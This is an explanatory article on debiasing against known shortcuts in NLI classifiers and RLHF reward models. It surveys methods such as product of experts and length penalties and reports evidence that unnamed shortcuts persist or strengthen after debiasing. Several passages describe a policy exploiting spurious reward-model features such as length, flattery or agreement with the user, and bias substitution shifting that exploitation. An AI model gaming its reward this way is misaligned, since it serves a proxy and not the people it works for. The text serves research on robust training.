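# Limits of debiasing against known bias types: why unnamed shortcuts remain exploitable

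## Shortcuts, and what it means to know a bias in advance

In machine learning, debiasing means training a model not to rely on features that predict the right answer in its training data but have nothing to do with the task. Many debiasing methods start from a feature that someone has already noticed. For example, someone finds that a text classifier relies on the number of words two sentences share, or that a model that scores chatbot answers favours long ones, and then changes the training so that using the feature no longer improves the model's results. A common objection is that this removes only the biases somebody thought of. That objection combines claims about what models learn with claims about what people know, and separating them requires some definitions.

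### Shortcuts and core features

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore fit the data: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance once the positions changed, so it had relied on position. Nothing in the data favoured shape, which people expect to matter because of assumptions they bring to the task.

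Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. The word also refers to the feature behind such a rule. This *shortcut*, or *spurious feature*, predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails when the correlation breaks. A *core feature* is one that people intend the model to use, such as shape. In one real system, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. This happened because it had learned to recognise the hospital, which a metal token on the scan could identify, and pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

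Neural networks can prefer a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed this with artificial data, separately varying how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it from the input. The core feature was right 90% of the time, but networks preferred a less reliable shortcut when it was easy enough to extract. The effect was mostly absent in linear models, appeared with a single nonlinear layer, and grew stronger with extra depth. Since a less predictive feature can become a shortcut if it is easy to extract, a dataset can contain a great many potential shortcuts.

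### The running example: natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The model answers *entailment* if the premise means the hypothesis must be true, *contradiction* if it means the hypothesis must be false, and *neutral* if the hypothesis could be either. Two large datasets dominate the research, SNLI from 2015 and MNLI from 2018. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

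People who write thousands of sentences for natural language inference datasets develop habits. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and the quickest way to write one that follows from it is to reuse its words. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these habits reveal the label by training a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. The classifier got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, even though the label depends on how the second sentence relates to the first. Always guessing the most common label gets 34 to 35%. Words like "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction. Neutral sentences tended to be long because workers added a purpose or a cause. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed second sentences used only words from the first, compared with 0.2% of the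 others.

Even the words that best predicted a label were fairly rare, which Gururangan and colleagues took as a sign that workers had used many different tricks. Some of these tricks were specific to the source material. In SNLI, "cat" signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs behind the dataset show dogs, and nobody would guess that cue from the definition of the task.

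Newer data still has the problem. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write the second sentences. A classifier that saw only those sentences reached 86 to 96% accuracy, against 72% on the human-written equivalent. The sentences contained the old cues and new ones, such as "swimming in a pool", which GPT-4 wrote into more than 10,000 of its contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that the words a second-sentence-only model tied most strongly to contradiction were still negations: "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on large language models that pick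 up a task from examples in the prompt, found both the negation and the overlap shortcut there and reported that larger models were often more prone to shortcuts than smaller ones.

### Testing for a shortcut

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and shares its shortcuts, so a high score on it does not show which rule the model follows. A *challenge set* is a test set built so that one particular shortcut gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI, which targets word overlap. A typical item pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor." Every word in the second sentence appears in the first, but the second does not follow from the first.

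McCoy and colleagues covered three versions of the overlap rule: the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, is an unbroken stretch of the first, or is a complete grammatical unit within it (as "The artist slept" is in "If the artist slept, the actor ran"). For each version, they wrote five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from every template. They then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then state of the art on MNLI. All four were almost always right where the rule gives the right answer, but mostly scored under 10% where it gives the wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowd workers scored 76% overall and did equally well on both halves, so the items are somewhat hard for people, but not because people rely on overlap.

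The training data explains much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, so a model can classify them with a second shortcut, "negation means contradiction", and keep the overlap rule intact.

Training examples are called *bias-aligned* if following the shortcut gives the right answer and *bias-conflicting* if it gives the wrong one. If labels for the shortcut exist, researchers can group the data by correct answer and shortcut (entailment with a negation word, entailment without, and so on) and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The groups can differ greatly in size. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, uses a version of MNLI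 in which the largest group has 67,376 training pairs and the smallest has 1,521.

A challenge set or a worst-group score tests for a shortcut that somebody has already described. A model could pass HANS and still treat "nobody" as proof of a contradiction. A *cross-dataset test*, which trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another for the same task, can also expose shortcuts that no one has described, since the two datasets may differ in those biases, but a drop in the score does not identify its cause.

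### The same problem in reward models

Shortcuts also matter when one model is trained to score well on another. This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in making a chatbot, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human judgement of which is better, and use them to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score *r*. The reward model is usually fitted by treating the probability that people prefer response A to response B as σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Finally, developers train the language model, now called the *policy*,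 to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, the policy can learn to write longer responses.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. The models they tested preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%. Human judges liked the lists nearly as much, so not all of that is error. But on jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The preference data is part of the cause. Where only one of two responses used a list, annotators had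 chosen that one 65.5% of the time.

Confidence belongs on the list too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard leaderboard, and found that accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of doubt. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

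Shortcuts are harder to distinguish from core features for rewards than for stars and moons, because a longer answer is sometimes a better one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally. Given a list of measurable features of a response, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features on the list are fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on the list, which somebody has to write, and on the set of responses considered. Lamparth and colleagues call that set the *audit distribution*, meaning the fixed responses on which people test a reward model, as opposed to the ones a policy produces after optimising against it. They use *bias substitution* to mean a repair that removes one shortcut from the reward and thereby moves the policy's exploitation to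 another.

### What a method has to be told

"Bias" here means any unwanted predictive feature, including social bias. If past hiring decisions favoured men, a candidate's gender predicts the label in a hiring dataset just as "nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI, and a model trained on those decisions can learn to use it. The consequences of the two biases are very different.

Debiasing methods differ in how much information about the shortcut they require. The most demanding need a shortcut label on every training example, such as a record of the background in each photograph. Others need only the type of shortcut. For example, if the second sentence of each pair is known to reveal too much about the label, a researcher can train a *bias-only model*, an auxiliary model that predicts from the shortcut alone, and use its correct predictions to identify the examples that the shortcut explains.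 Both kinds are *known-bias methods*, which require labels or a description of the shortcut to be removed. A *bias-agnostic method* requires neither. The boundary is blurred, however, because Yang and colleagues point out that several methods that train without shortcut labels still use them in the validation set, the held-out data on which researchers choose a method's settings.

"Unknown bias" is looser still, and papers use it for at least three situations.

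- **Unlabelled.** People know the shortcut, but nobody has marked which examples contain it. For negation a word search settles this in seconds. For vagueness it may take human readers. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, give the cost of such supervision as a main reason for doing without it.
- **Withheld.** Researchers know the shortcut and keep it from the method. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, say openly that they simulate ignorance in this way: they train without using anything known about word overlap and then test on HANS. By their definition a bias is unknown when the available information is too imprecise for existing methods to pick out the affected examples.
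- **Unconceived.** Nobody has thought of it. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, came across a candidate by accident. They were sorting 1,000 training pairs that a small model had got confidently wrong, looking for negation and overlap, when they noticed that gloomy words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to draw a verdict of contradiction. Fein and colleagues likewise found that reward models favour answers in certain positions in a list, which others had reported for language models but not for reward models, and that scores vary with how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models.

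Researchers cannot deliberately test a debiasing method on a shortcut nobody has thought of, because designing the test would require describing the shortcut. Instead, they test the method on a known shortcut without telling it about that shortcut. If a method that was told nothing about overlap does well on HANS, the result is direct evidence about overlap, but extending it to shortcuts nobody has thought of requires assuming that they resemble the well-known ones.

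### The argument in premises

With these terms the objection to known-bias methods looks like this:

1. A model trained on a real dataset uses several shortcuts.
2. People have listed some of them and missed others.
3. A known-bias method acts only on the shortcuts in the list.
4. So the remaining shortcuts stay usable after debiasing.

Premise 1 is empirical, and the NLI results above bear on it. Premise 2 is also empirical, though one can only ever show that a list is incomplete, by adding to it, and never that it is complete. Premise 3 is partly true by construction, since the method receives no information about anything off the list, but whether its effects are limited to the listed biases is an empirical question. Shortcuts occur together in the same examples, so a change aimed at one can affect others or create a new one. For example, Gururangan and colleagues noted that deleting every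 contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

The conclusion is only that a shortcut left in the data is usable. The debiased model might rely on it less than before, as much as before, or more, and the four lines above do not establish which. For reward models, the argument also needs the empirical premise that a policy trained against the score will find the remaining shortcuts.

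## How a known bias is removed

Whether a known-bias method affects only the shortcuts on its list depends on how it uses the list in training. The methods that researchers devised for text classifiers in 2019 and 2020 usually use it through a bias-only model, and their equations show what happens to an unlisted shortcut. Developers of reward models later adopted a simpler version of the idea, in which they estimate how much a feature adds to the score and subtract that amount.

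### From a named bias to a bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, set out a procedure that looks like this for word overlap:

1. Someone names the bias. Here it is that entailed sentences in MNLI tend to reuse words from the first sentence.
2. The researchers turn the name into features and train a small classifier on MNLI that sees nothing else. Clark and colleagues used five: whether the second sentence is a stretch of the first, whether all its words appear in the first, what share of them do, and the average and maximum distance in meaning between the words of one sentence and their nearest counterparts in the other.
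3. They freeze this bias-only model and train the main model, BERT, on the same data. The bias-only model's predictions alter the loss on each example.
4. They discard the bias-only model and test BERT alone.

Knowledge about the bias enters only at steps 1 and 2. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at once instead of in sequence, but they also state that one must know the possible types of shortcut beforehand. To choose the features, He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, suggest giving a classifier input that is insufficient for the task, such as the second sentence alone, and treating any example it still predicts well as probably biased. They add that such features may not capture all the bias in a dataset.

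The bias-only model's features can also capture too much. He and colleagues gave a bias-only model all the words of both sentences but not their order. Correcting for it reduced the MNLI accuracy of a simple main model that compares words from 72.2% to 56.3%, because the bias-only model already covered most of what the simple model could learn. BERT, which can learn more, lost only 2.4 points.

### Three ways to use its predictions

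For each training example, the bias-only model assigns probability *b* to the correct label, and the main model assigns it probability *p*. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, averaged over all examples.

*Example reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by one minus *b*:

loss = −(1 − *b*) log *p*

An example keeps 5% of its weight if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and 95% of its weight if that probability is only 5%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues square the weight, which would cut the 5% to 0.25%.

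Reweighting works badly when the shortcut rules out some answers without identifying the correct one. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial token to MNLI that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, which effectively ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. On test data where the token was random, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%. Product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random tokens.

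*Product of experts* combines the two models' predictions over all the labels. For each label it adds the two log-probabilities, and then it rescales the results so that they sum to one as probabilities:

combined prediction = softmax(log *p* + log *b*), where *p* and *b* now cover every label

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined prediction but updates only the main model. When the bias-only model is already right about an example, the combined prediction is nearly right too, so the example changes the main model very little.

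Multiplying the probabilities in this way is justified if the biased features and the rest of the example are independent given the label, which is often untrue. In another of Clark and colleagues' artificial datasets, a second token showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model in those cases. When tested alone, it gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%. A model that ignored that token would have given it 33%, so the correction had left the main model with the opposite bias. A variant called *learned-mixin*, in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, solved this. On some other datasets, though, it learned to give the bias-only model almost no weight. Clark and colleagues had to add a penalty to discourage this, and they chose its strength on the test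 set.

*Confidence regularisation* leaves the examples in place and changes the answer that the main model is trained to give. In the version of Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, a teacher with the same architecture as the main model first trains in the ordinary way. The method raises the teacher's probability *t* for each label to the power 1 − *b* and rescales:

target for label *k* = *t*ₖ^(1 − *b*) / Σⱼ *t*ⱼ^(1 − *b*)

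The main model then trains to match these targets. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 5% and 5%. If *b* is 0.95, the target for the top label drops to 37% and the other two rise to just under 32% each, so the main model learns to make less confident predictions on examples that the shortcut solves. If *b* is close to zero, the target for the top label stays at about 90%. Product of experts makes so little use of the examples the shortcut solves that it effectively shrinks the training set, and Utama and colleagues wanted to avoid this.

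### The gradient of product of experts

The case of two labels shows what product of experts does to a single example. Let the correct label be the positive one. Each model's output is then a single number, *m* for the main model and *w* for the bias-only model, which σ turns into a probability of the correct label. Adding log-probabilities comes to the same thing as adding these numbers, so the combined probability is σ(*m* + *w*), and Sanh and colleagues write the loss as

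*L* = −log σ(*m* + *w*) = −*m* − *w* + log(1 + exp(*m* + *w*))

The bias-only model is frozen, so *w* is a constant. Differentiating with respect to *m* gives −1 from the first term and exp(*m* + *w*) / (1 + exp(*m* + *w*)), which is σ(*m* + *w*), from the last:

d*L*/d*m* = σ(*m* + *w*) − 1

The gradient is always negative, so training pushes *m* up, towards the correct label, and a larger gradient pushes harder. When the main model is undecided (*m* = 0), the size of the push depends on the bias-only model as follows.

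| Bias-only model | *w* | Its probability for the correct label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2.94 | 95% | −0.05 |
| Uninformed | 0 | 50% | −0.50 |
| Confident and wrong | −2.94 | 5% | −0.95 |

A bias-conflicting example therefore produces a gradient 19 times as large as a bias-aligned one does. Its gradient also takes longer to shrink. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks to −0.05 when *m* reaches 2.94, but with *w* at −2.94, *m* must reach 5.88.

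When *w* is zero, the gradient is σ(*m*) − 1 for every value of *m*, the same as in ordinary cross-entropy. He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. show that, for any number of labels, the gradient is also unchanged when the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, and falls to zero when that model is certain of the correct label.

If a contradiction has "nobody" in its second sentence and its word overlap gives no information about the label, a bias-only model built on overlap has *w* = 0 for that example. The update to any parameter of the main model is d*L*/d*m* times that parameter's effect on *m*, and both factors are the same as in ordinary training. The main model therefore learns from this example to connect "nobody" with contradiction as strongly as it would without debiasing.

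Clark and colleagues' real bias-only model leaves a similar gap. They constrained it to give *neutral* and *contradiction* equal probabilities because HANS only distinguishes entailment from everything else. Multiplying the main model's probabilities for those two labels by the same factor does not change their ratio, so nothing in the loss discourages the main model from using negation words to choose between them.

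The derivation covers one example at a time. Over a whole training run, the weights of other examples also change, which can strengthen an unlisted shortcut. For example, the negation shortcut gives the correct label for about half of the MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to contradict the overlap rule, and product of experts aimed at overlap gives such pairs more weight.

Much the same holds for the other two losses. With three labels, an uninformed bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of one third, so reweighting multiplies the loss by two thirds. This makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction. In confidence regularisation, the targets come from a teacher trained in the ordinary way, so they include the effect of any unlisted shortcut the teacher learned. An uninformed bias-only model would lower the teacher's 90% confidence to about 77%, whether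 the teacher relied on both sentences or only on the word "nobody".

### Group labels and added examples

Two other kinds of known-bias method do without a bias-only model. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) requires a label for the shortcut on every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by label and negation word. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, whereas group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

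minimise over models: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

At first, group DRO barely raised BERT's worst-group accuracy, from 65.7% to 66.4%. A large network can fit its training set almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group, including the one where the model did worst on new data. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training before the model could fit everything, and worst-group accuracy with group DRO reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped early. Average accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

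The model does not need group labels once it is in use, but the maximum covers only groups that somebody defined. The six groups do not separate examples by whether they contain the SNLI cue "cat", for example, so a model could do badly on examples with the cue, or on those without it, while the average loss in each group stayed low.

*Targeted data augmentation* requires knowing only the type of shortcut, and adds training examples on which the shortcut fails. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair *neutral*. They added at most 1,215 such pairs to a training set of 297,000. On the HANS items where every word of the second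 sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow from it, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

The gain extended to constructions that were not in the added pairs. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented sentence structure and needed only a little more training to use it for this task. Passive sentences were an exception, at 13% even with the largest set of swapped pairs. McCoy and colleagues had earlier added HANS-like examples to the training data and found improvement on some held-out sentence types, though they warned that the models might still rely on overlap elsewhere. Augmentation can therefore help with constructions that are not in the added examples, but in both experiments the models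 improved on other forms of the same overlap shortcut. Accuracy also fell on the overlap items where the shortcut gives the right answer.

### Results on HANS

The main results for these methods date from 2019 and 2020 and concern BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that newer models overtook long ago. In their other 2020 paper, on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on HANS is 61.5% with ordinary training. When the overlap bias is known, accuracy is 69.2% with reweighting, 67.9% with product of experts and 69.1% with confidence regularisation. They copied these last three results from earlier papers whose baselines differed slightly, so it is safer to compare each result with the baseline from its own paper.

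| Method | Reported by | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, debiased | MNLI, ordinary training | MNLI, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 69.2% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Product of experts, trained jointly | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9% | 66.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting with squared weights | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9% | 69.3% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
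| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | 61.1% | 69.1% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Gains of four to eight points are real but modest, given that guessing scores 50% and crowd workers scored 76%. The averages also combine a large rise on one half of HANS with a large fall on the other. In Clark and colleagues' results for product of experts, accuracy rose from about 26% to 71% on the items where the overlap rule fails, but fell from 98% to 65% on the items where it works. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the model predicting "entailment" less often, rather than from interpreting the sentences better.

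Part of the gain does not depend on knowing the bias. When Utama and colleagues ran confidence regularisation without the bias-only model, training BERT on its teacher's unmodified predictions, HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. This step uses no information about word overlap, yet it produced roughly two fifths of the full method's improvement.

The method's success on MNLI also depends on how common the shortcut is. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone were enough to solve almost 80% of the training examples in a Quora dataset, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Most of the softened targets were close to even, which left the main model little to learn from. On a challenge set of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning, confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts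 raised it to 49.9%, but accuracy on the true duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

### Subtracting a feature from a reward

For reward models the usual correction works on the score itself. Lamparth and colleagues give its general form. Start with a list of measurable features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as length and politeness, and a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution. A linear regression of the score on these features produces a coefficient *g* for each one: the amount by which the score rises per unit of the feature when the others stay the same. To correct for feature *i*, subtract its share:

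corrected score = score − *g*ᵢφᵢ

Suppose the regression shows that a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model scores a 100-token answer at 1.0 and a 300-token answer at 1.6. The correction subtracts 0.5 from the first score and 1.5 from the second, so the short answer now scores higher, at 0.5 against 0.1.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that, on the audit distribution, this brings the coefficient of the chosen feature to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. This result is the reward-model counterpart of the gradient at *w* = 0. If flattery is on the list, for example, correcting for length does not change how much flattery raises the score. The proof does not cover other distributions or how a policy responds to the corrected score.

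The crudest way to remove a length bias is a *length penalty* with a coefficient set by hand. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) subtract the coefficient times the number of tokens from the reward while they train the policy. They adjust the coefficient by trial because the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the policy's responses change.

ODIN, their own method, builds the separation into the reward model. The model has two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length, and the usual training on human preferences applies to their sum. An additional term in the loss pushes the length head's score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head's score not to:

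additional loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

Before training the policy, the developers discard the length head, much as Clark and colleagues discard the bias-only model. Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length, and that policies trained on the quality head do better at a given length than policies trained with a penalty. But "quality" means whatever helps to predict the preferences and does not correlate with length. If annotators favour confident answers, and confidence is unrelated to length, the preference for confidence ends up in the quality head.

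Product of experts has also been used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied it to length bias. Developers can also assemble preference pairs of equal length, a method that Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list among the fixes for specific biases. The version of their own method that they test learns a representation of the response that is independent of a chosen measurement, such as length. They state that "bias-free" then means free of spurious information relative to that measurement.

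A correction can also act inside a reward model that has already been trained. Fein and colleagues collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, for instance a concise and a wordy correct solution to the same maths problem. They record the model's final internal state *h*, a long list of numbers, for each response. The average state for wordy solutions minus the average for concise ones, scaled to length one, gives a direction *d* that stands for wordiness. They then remove the part of every state that lies along it:

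corrected *h* = *h* − (*d* · *h*)*d*

In a typical reward model the last layer is linear, so the score is *v* · *h* for some fixed *v*. The corrected score is *v* · *h* − (*v* · *d*)(*d* · *h*). This has the same form as before, where *d* · *h* measures the feature and *v* · *d* is the score's reliance on it.

Removing a direction reduced the biases that Fein and colleagues found for length, expressed uncertainty and position, and it did not significantly lower accuracy on a general benchmark. It also repaired an earlier overcorrection for length. An older reward model in their test favoured wordy answers, as expected, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for length, could prefer a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one.

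The method worked poorly on sycophancy and the preference for particular models' writing styles, although Fein and colleagues had named both, because no single direction captured either bias well. Few of the other corrections were built for such biases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested a new method on sycophancy but compared it mainly with an uncorrected reward model and one general-purpose method, because the other debiasing methods either targeted length or had no public code.

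## What happens to the shortcuts that were not named

There is strong evidence that unlisted shortcuts remain after debiasing, but the evidence that models come to rely on them more is mixed. It depends on how reliance is defined, because a model's answers can follow a shortcut more often even when the model gives it no extra weight.

### A worked example

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite images with two built-in shortcuts: the background and an object to the right of the car. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan or hatchback, or country, such as a truck or van. The background matches the car type in 95% of the training images, with an alley or crosswalk behind urban cars and a forest road behind country cars. The object also matches the car type in 95% of the training images, for example a stop sign for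 urban cars and a cow for country cars.

The two matches are independent, so very few images have both cues misaligned. *GRIT* (2025), which uses the dataset to test another training method, reports that of the 4,000 training images for each type of car, 3,610 have both cues aligned, 190 have only the background misaligned, 190 have only the object misaligned, and 10 have both misaligned.

A cue's strength can be measured by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is right to how often it is wrong. The background and the object each have log-odds of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose the model reads the car's shape correctly 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If the cues are independent, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds, counting cues for "urban" as positive and cues for "country" as negative. A positive total means "urban".

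For an image of an urban car in an alley, next to a cow, the total is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = +2.20, which is right. If someone notices the background shortcut and removes it completely, the total becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, which is wrong. The table gives the totals for every kind of urban-car image, assuming the model reads the shape correctly.

| Background and object | All three cues | Background removed |
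|---|---|---|
| Urban, urban | +8.08 | +5.14 |
| Country, urban | +2.20 | +5.14 |
| Urban, country | +2.20 | −0.74 |
| Country, country | −3.68 | −0.74 |

The object's weight is 2.94 in both columns, so the shortcut is as strong as before. With three cues, any two outweigh the third, so the model in effect follows the majority. Once the background cue is removed, the object always outweighs the shape. On a test set where the backgrounds and objects are unrelated to the car, the share of answers that agree with the object rises from 75% to 100%.

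In the worst case, where both cues are misaligned, the total improves from −3.68 to −0.74, but the answer is still wrong. The harm also depends on how reliable the core feature is. If the model read the shape correctly 97% of the time, its log-odds would be 3.48. Removing the background shortcut would then be enough for the model to get all four kinds of image right whenever it read the shape correctly, even with the object shortcut intact.

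### What the arithmetic leaves out

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves a general version of this result for linear models with any number of shortcuts. Removing some shortcuts sets their weights to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A group of examples goes from right to wrong if the removed shortcut pointed to the correct answer and the group's total log-odds were positive but no larger than that shortcut's log-odds. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. For example, the alley had been cancelling out the effect of the cow. Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as more shortcuts are removed, and that every group is right once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

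Product of experts gives the same totals under these assumptions. The bias-only model supplies the background's 2.94 during training, so the main model has to learn only the remaining 2.20 for the shape and 2.94 for the object.

The example assumes that the cues are independent for a given type of car, that the model weighs each one by its log-odds, and that the removal affects nothing else. Real networks don't weigh cues this way. Hermann and colleagues showed that networks can rely more on a feature that is easy to extract than on one that predicts better. In one experiment in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the dog pictures were brighter than the cat pictures, and the network classified them by brightness alone.

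*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation. Once a network classifies an example correctly with one feature, that example's gradient is close to zero, so the network learns little about the other features from it. The paper proves that, in a simplified network with two features that interact during training, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

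The relationship also holds in reverse, so weakening the dominant feature lets the model respond more strongly to the other one. A debiasing method is meant to strengthen the response to the car's shape. But if the other feature is the object, the model relies more on an unnamed shortcut than before, which never happens in the log-odds example. Experiments therefore have to determine which feature gains weight.

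### A hidden bias planted on purpose

In an ordinary dataset, researchers cannot measure what happens to the shortcuts they missed. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) avoided this problem by building six datasets with exactly two planted shortcuts. They debiased BERT against one shortcut and treated the other as unknown.

Three of the datasets use pairs of number sequences. In "sum numbers", for example, the model must decide whether the first five numbers of one sequence add up to more than the first five of the other. The targeted shortcut is a single token. A "1" somewhere in the input signals one answer, and a "2" signals the other. The hidden shortcut is an overlap between the sequences. The answer is positive if their last numbers match and negative if their second-to-last numbers match. The other three datasets use sentences and test synonyms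 and antonyms, logical operators, and pronouns that take common sense to resolve.

Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut as the probability that the model gives the answer the shortcut points to. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence, and 1 means the answer always follows it. They tested the three methods whose equations appear above, using a bias-only model that assigned each answer a probability of 50% when the targeted token was absent.

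By the usual standard, reweighting worked perfectly on "sum numbers", reducing reliance on the targeted shortcut from 0.978 to 0.499. But reliance on the hidden shortcut rose from 0.606 to 0.904, and accuracy on test data without either shortcut fell from 83.0% to 80.1%. A researcher who knew only about the token and tested the model on a challenge set for it would have seen a complete success.

The table gives reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six datasets, averaged over five training runs.

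| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum numbers | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorisation | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical operators | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

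Debiasing increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in 15 of the 18 cases, so Ravichander and colleagues' claim that it did so "consistently" is slightly too strong. Reliance fell in the other three cases, all with confidence regularisation, which changed it by less than 0.08 in every dataset. That method also left more of the targeted shortcut in place on some tasks (0.683 on common sense, down from 0.924), and on "greater number" it reduced accuracy on clean data from 94.5% to 85.5%.

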